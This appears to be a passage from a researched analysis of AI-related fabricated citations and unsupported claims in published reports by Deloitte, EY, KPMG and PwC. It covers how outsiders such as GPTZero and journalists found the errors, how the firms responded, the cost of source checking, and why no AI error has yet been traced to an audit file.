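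Deloitte sent corrected versions of both documents on 26 September, after a review directed by its chief risk officer. It had amended the references and rewritten the summary of the court case, but maintained that no finding or recommendation had changed. It had also added a disclosure about the tool that analysed the code, but its covering letter does not mention disclosing the tools that caused the citation errors. The new version went online on 3 October, according to Region, an Australian news site. On the download page, DEWR (2025) describes "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes", which leaves out the rewritten summary.

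Deloitte's claim that the findings still stand is plausible for its analysis of the code, since citing an invented law book doesn't change what the software does. The claim is less convincing where the report relies on legal scholarship. Readers have to take the firm's word that the findings hold, which is a problem for a report commissioned to provide assurance.

### Deloitte's health plan in Canada

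Deloitte's Canadian firm wrote a 526-page plan for staffing the health service of Newfoundland and Labrador. The plan cost nearly C$1.6 million, and the province published it in May 2025. Six months later, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to papers that did not exist or appeared not to exist.

The newspaper asked the supposed authors about the citations. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor, replied that her team had never done the cost-effectiveness study the plan cited and had never had the financial data for it. Gail Tomblin Murphy said that another paper "does not exist" and that she had worked with only three of its six other named authors. The plan's link for a third citation led to an article on a different subject.

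The plan drew conclusions about cost-effectiveness from made-up papers (Fortune, 2025). It cited one for the claim that recruiting locally is usually the cheapest option, and another for the claim that financial incentives save money over time. Both claims may be true, but the plan needed real evidence for them.

The province told Global News that Deloitte had acknowledged the wrong citations (*Deloitte report for Newfoundland government found to have apparently false citations*). Deloitte accepted full responsibility for the quality of its work and stood by its recommendations (The Independent, *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*). According to the news aggregator Particle News, the firm said AI had not written the report but had helped with a small number of citations. Deloitte later submitted an amended version, according to ACCA's AB magazine.

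The government asked Deloitte to review the whole plan. CFJC Today reported in 2026 that the province was tightening its rules for contractors and "reviewing options related to compensation". The province had another reason to act, because a few months earlier journalists had found false citations in its education plan, which Deloitte did not write.

Deloitte Canada's plan was still online three months after the errors in the Australian report became public. The two national firms are separate legal entities, so the Canadian firm may not have seen a reason to recheck its work. But when a firm traces an error to a way of using AI, it should look for other work produced the same way.

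### EY Canada and the US$200 billion

In late 2025, EY Canada published *Points of Attack*, a 44-page study of fraud in customer loyalty schemes. According to the industry association BIIA, EY's consultants used it to market their cyber security business. On 14 May 2026, GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false citations, published its findings about the study. It had used an automated search to find suspicious references in public reports from large consulting firms, and a person then checked the results.

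GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* alleges that most of the references in an EY Canada study were hallucinations. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026) gives the count as 16 out of 27. Almost all the links in the study's list of sources were broken or fake.

The best-known error can be found without a search. In its summary, EY valued the world's loyalty points at US$200 billion and said that customers leave 30–50% of them unused. On page 10, it gave US$200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. If at most half the points are unused, the total would have to be at least US$400 billion. Anyone comparing the two pages could have noticed the error, and a fixed rule could have flagged that the same figure had two descriptions.

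For the second figure, EY cited a McKinsey report that doesn't exist. GPTZero found the same citation in a post on a financial technology website from six months earlier. If EY's team or its tool took the reference from there, someone else invented it, and a search for the title would have seemed to confirm that the report was real. A checker has to find the McKinsey report itself, because other pages can cite a report that doesn't exist.

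EY Canada removed the study and told National Technology News that it was examining how the study was approved (*EY withdraws AI-generated cybersecurity report after fabricated citations found*). The claim that AI wrote most of the text is an estimate from GPTZero, not an admission by EY.

### KPMG's report on AI agents

KPMG International published *Total Experience*, a report on customer service and AI agents, on 28 October 2025, and GPTZero published its analysis of the report on 12 June 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026). In the KPMG instalment of *Chasing the Hallucinations*, GPTZero judged only 5 of the report's 45 citations accurate. Another 28 seemed to point to real sources but had a wrong title, author or date, and 12 were too vague to match to any source.

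GPTZero also judged whether the 33 sources it could match supported KPMG's claims. Putting its two sets of verdicts together shows how little a correct citation proves:

| Citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Real source, wrong details (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

A check of citation accuracy alone would have passed five citations, only one of which fully supported its claim. It would also have flagged 11 citations whose sources supported the text. These numbers are rough because GPTZero often had to guess which source KPMG meant, and some of its verdicts are debatable.

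Some of the mismatches would be obvious to anyone who opened the source. KPMG cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway was using AI agents, years before such products were on sale. In a case study of the Dutch telecoms company KPN, the "agents" in the source were human staff. GPTZero suspects that someone asked an AI research tool for examples of AI agents and that the tool returned cases that did not involve them.

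The organisations described in KPMG's report provided stronger evidence of its errors than GPTZero's software could. According to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*, UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London were among those that disputed what KPMG had written about them. GPTZero had classed the sources for all four as "does not support", including the UBS source, whose citation was one of the five accurate ones. KPMG could have sent each organisation the paragraph about it before publication, just as auditors ask a client's customer to confirm a balance.

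KPMG withdrew the report and began an investigation. The system that KPMG's staff used, if any, and the extent of its role remain unconfirmed.

### PwC's Middle East reports

In July 2026 GPTZero examined four reports that PwC Middle East had published between October 2024 and 2026. The oldest had been public for about 21 months. The PwC instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* is unusual because only four citations across the reports met GPTZero's definition of a fake. Most of the faults it describes are claims attributed to real sources that don't support them.

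One report listed 13 million public charging points for electric cars in China, but its source, an International Energy Agency publication, lists 3.58 million for 2024. Another report cited a web page on packaging recycling rules to support a claim about batteries. Any check that looks only for dead links and missing titles would miss these errors.

The most serious allegation concerns *Transforming Governance*, in which PwC described a method called Citizen Pulse for collecting the public's views. PwC wrote that public bodies in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Australia were using it. GPTZero found no mention of Citizen Pulse in any of the sources cited for these claims, and concluded that PwC had invented both the product and the customers. That conclusion may go too far, because GPTZero also found some evidence that PwC Australia ran surveys under the same name between 2018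 and 2023. A colleague who knew which clients had bought the product could have confirmed or corrected the claims before publication.

How much AI contributed is also uncertain. *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one link in a PwC report ended in a tag that ChatGPT adds. The tag suggests that someone got the link from ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT wrote the surrounding text. GPTZero's detector scored *Transforming Governance* as 84% likely to be entirely AI-generated, but this is only a software estimate. The reports also had mistakes that look human, including a duplicated paragraph and a missing reference. The technology site The Decoder questions whether AI is really the problem.

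The Financial Times verified GPTZero's findings, according to International Accounting Bulletin. PwC Middle East told the newspaper that it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations". If a real source doesn't support a claim, the claim may have to change too.

### The cases side by side

| Report | Time before exposure | How outsiders found the errors | Check that should have caught them | Firm's response |
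|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | 7 weeks from the report's date | An academic noticed false references | Look up each title and open the court order | Admitted AI errors to the government, corrected both documents, agreed to a partial refund |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | 6 months | Journalists asked the named authors | Look up each title | Acknowledged wrong citations, stood by the recommendations, amended the report |
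| EY Canada | About half a year | GPTZero's automated search and manual check | Open each source and compare figures between pages | Removed the study and examined its approval |
| KPMG International | 7½ months | GPTZero's search, then the organisations described | Read each source and ask the organisations | Withdrew the report and began an investigation |
| PwC Middle East | Up to 21 months | GPTZero's search, which the Financial Times verified | Read each source and ask colleagues about the product | Said it was updating some citations |

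The clearest change in policy came from a client, the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, rather than from one of the firms.

### Would simple source checks have prevented this?

Looking up the references would have caught the non-existent books and papers in both Deloitte reports, many of EY's sources and PwC's four fake references, but not the unsupported claims that make up most of the PwC case and some of the worst in KPMG's. To catch those, a person or a tool has to read the source and compare it with the sentence that cites it, which is the harder form of tracing.

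If a checker needed five minutes to confirm that a reference exists, checking the roughly 140 entries in Deloitte's Australian report would take about 12 hours. Reading the relevant passage in each source, at 20 minutes apiece, would take about 47 hours. That is a modest amount of work on a A$439,000 contract, though it might be a large share of the budget for a marketing paper.

According to Deloitte's letter, the firm had trained its staff to compare AI output with the sources, and a review took place. The client then checked the links. The errors are therefore hard to blame on the lack of a rule. Complete source checks would probably have prevented most of them, but a firm can't assume its reviewers do complete checks. It could test its reviewers by adding a few false references to drafts.

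Software can help find flawed citations. GPTZero, which has an obvious interest in the claim, says its tool catches 99 out of 100 of them, but concedes that it raises more false alarms because it flags anything it can't verify online. The tool would be much less useful for an audit file, where most of the evidence is confidential.

The firms' failures are better evidence about unchecked drafts than about what automated checks can do, though some writers have drawn sweeping conclusions from them. Gaetano (2026), in *False info, real problems*, describes hallucinations as a problem that even the largest accounting firms haven't brought under control, which is fair. Germer (2026), in *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, treats the failures as support for deeper doubts about AI in auditing, but there is no evidence in any of these cases that a firm relied on a second AI to check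 the first. Automated searches led to the discovery of three of the five cases, and people confirmed the results.

### What outsiders can't check

False references dominate the known cases partly because outsiders can easily find them by searching for the cited work. Nobody outside Deloitte and its client can check a figure or summary drawn from a confidential interview. The recheck of the Australian report labels references to interview records "Accurate", with a note that the records are held on file and aren't publicly available.

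Audit files consist largely of such material. If an AI tool misread a contract or left a clause out of a summary, the error would probably never appear in a list like this one. The high share of invented references among the public cases is therefore weak evidence of which errors are most common in audits.

GPTZero's method adds another bias, because it looked for suspicious reports from large consulting firms and published those in which it found problems. Without the number of reports it scanned, nobody can calculate an error rate for the firms or compare them with smaller competitors.

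### No known case from an audit file

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly traced an AI error to an audit file, a public auditor's report or an enforcement action against an auditor. The closest example is the Dutch regulator's account of an auditor who pasted a chatbot's conclusion into a file, but the regulator did not report that the conclusion was wrong.

This absence is weak evidence that such errors are rare, since enforcement takes years. In October 2026 the FRC announced penalties over Deloitte's audits of the transport company Go-Ahead for the financial years 2016 to 2020 (*Sanctions against Deloitte LLP*, 2026). Three months earlier, PwC was fined over its audits of the engineering company Babcock for 2019 and 2020 (*PwC and UK partner hit with £3M fine over Babcock audit*, Accounting Today, 2026). On 1 December 2026, Prickett reported penalties for 23 breaches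 in the audit work on Greensill Capital, a finance company that collapsed in 2021 (*UK auditors of defunct Greensill Capital fined $922,000*, 2026).

All of that work predates the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. In the Go-Ahead case, more than six years passed between the end of the last financial year and the penalty. With a similar delay, a penalty for an AI error in the audit of a company's 2025 accounts would come around 2032.
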